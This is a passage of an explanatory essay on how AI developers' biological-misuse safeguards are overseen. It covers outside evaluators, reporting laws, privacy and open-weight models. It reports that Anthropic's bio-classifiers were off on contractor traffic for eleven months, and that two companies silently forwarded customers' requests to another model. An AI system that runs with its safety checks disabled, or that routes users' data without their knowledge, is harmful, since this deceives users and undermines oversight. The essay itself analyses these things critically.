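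Outside scrutiny can affect what the public reads. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed another section of Anthropic's public report, on the risk from AI that automates research. It published its original review and an updated one, explained the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise the report accordingly.

SecureBio is not entirely independent of the companies it assesses. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio licensed its tests to several leading developers, supplied data used to design their models, and received grants from the developers' forum. SecureBio says it discloses its funding, never accepts money that depends on the results, and gives developers no control over its work. It also states publicly when it thinks it has too little access to a model. Its published report on the faulty early version of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests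 that it is willing to embarrass a developer.

Dependence on a single evaluator may be a bigger problem than bias. According to Mueller and Donoughe, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have cited SecureBio's tests in documents on their models or risk management. If those tests fail to detect a dangerous ability, all five companies could miss it, much as a gap in a shared database affects every DNA supplier that uses it. Using more evaluators with different methods would reduce that risk.

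Companies can also stop voluntary reviews. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 later in the year, it disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risk, although it had given outsiders a version to test for other risks.

Some safeguard failures can be seen only from inside the company. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months its biological classifiers had not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate the model's answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. These figures count people and exchanges and do not measure misuse. A safeguard that performs well in an outside test gives no protection where the company has not switched it on, and an evaluator who receives only the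 finished model would not discover the gap.

### What the law requires

Laws have begun to require some of these voluntary steps. The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, as *BioTIER* notes. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include help with biological weapons, and report serious incidents to the authorities. The power to fine developers that do not comply was due to begin in August 2026.

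California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but they do not have to hire any. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

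These laws would probably not have required Anthropic to report any of its five cases, because they define an incident mainly as harm that has already occurred or a serious failure of control over the model. A scientist's troubling grant application is neither. Lawmakers could add a duty to report suspicious users, as many countries require banks to report suspected money laundering, but they would have to define "suspicious" narrowly. A company that faces fines for not reporting will report almost anything, and Strom and colleagues found that American agencies were already unable to systematically review the tips they received.

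### Privacy

The records that expose a dangerous project also contain much private and confidential material. Anthropic's investigators had to examine unpublished research plans to understand the five cases, and an honest scientist doing similar work could face the same scrutiny. Researchers who fear that a competitor, a foreign government or the press might learn of their ideas have good reason to object to this.

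Anthropic reports that two Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. These customers had not chosen to share anything with Anthropic. They included people working with sensitive government and company data, and Anthropic described several of them in its report without naming them.

Anthropic responds that a company can't safely offer advanced biological capabilities unless it verifies its users and keeps some data to identify misuse. It withheld the scientists' identities because naming them or their laboratories could put them at risk. For businesses with confidential work, Anthropic plans to store data in systems the customer controls. Until then, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without Anthropic retaining their data.

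These promises are hard to combine because investigators need records to reconstruct weeks of research, while a customer with trade secrets may want assurance that the company keeps none. A reasonable compromise would be to require record-keeping for access to restricted biology and leave it optional for most other work. Scientists could then decide whether the extra help was worth the loss of confidentiality.

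Using these records as intelligence raises a separate concern about accountability. Anthropic observes that users inadvertently disclose secrets useful for defense, and that AI companies now see things governments do not. Intelligence agencies in democracies answer to courts and legislatures for what they collect, but a company that passes on what it has read is constrained mainly by its own policies. Its customers cannot find out how often this happens.

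### What the records leave out

Companies also decide which cases the public hears about. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that journalists were repeating Anthropic's claims although nobody could verify them. The complaint has some merit, since outsiders cannot check the five cases without names or places. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to look responsible. Ortutay (2026) notes in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* that the company planned to sell shares to the public that fall, and the remedy Anthropic proposed, trusted access, is a service it offers. But a company interested only in its image would hardly have disclosed that its model wrote a complete orthopoxvirus proposal or that a banned operator returned within days.

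Better figures would help more than additional stories. The Federal Select Agent Program publishes the number of people it refused, losses laboratories reported and matters it referred to the FBI. AI companies could similarly publish their annual numbers of biological flags, human reviews, bans, successful appeals and referrals. The number of bans would not show how many attacks were foiled, because that depends on what each user intended and whether the ban made a difference, which usually only the authorities could find out.

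None of this applies to open-weight models that people run on their own computers. Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer has no record of their questions and no account to close, and the first outsider able to notice anything may be a DNA supplier or a landlord. Developers can still test a model before release and compare it with what is already available, which can help show whether it adds to the danger. *Beam Model Technical Report (2026)* compared the Beam model with 12 open models and rated its effect on the risk of biological weapons as "Limited".
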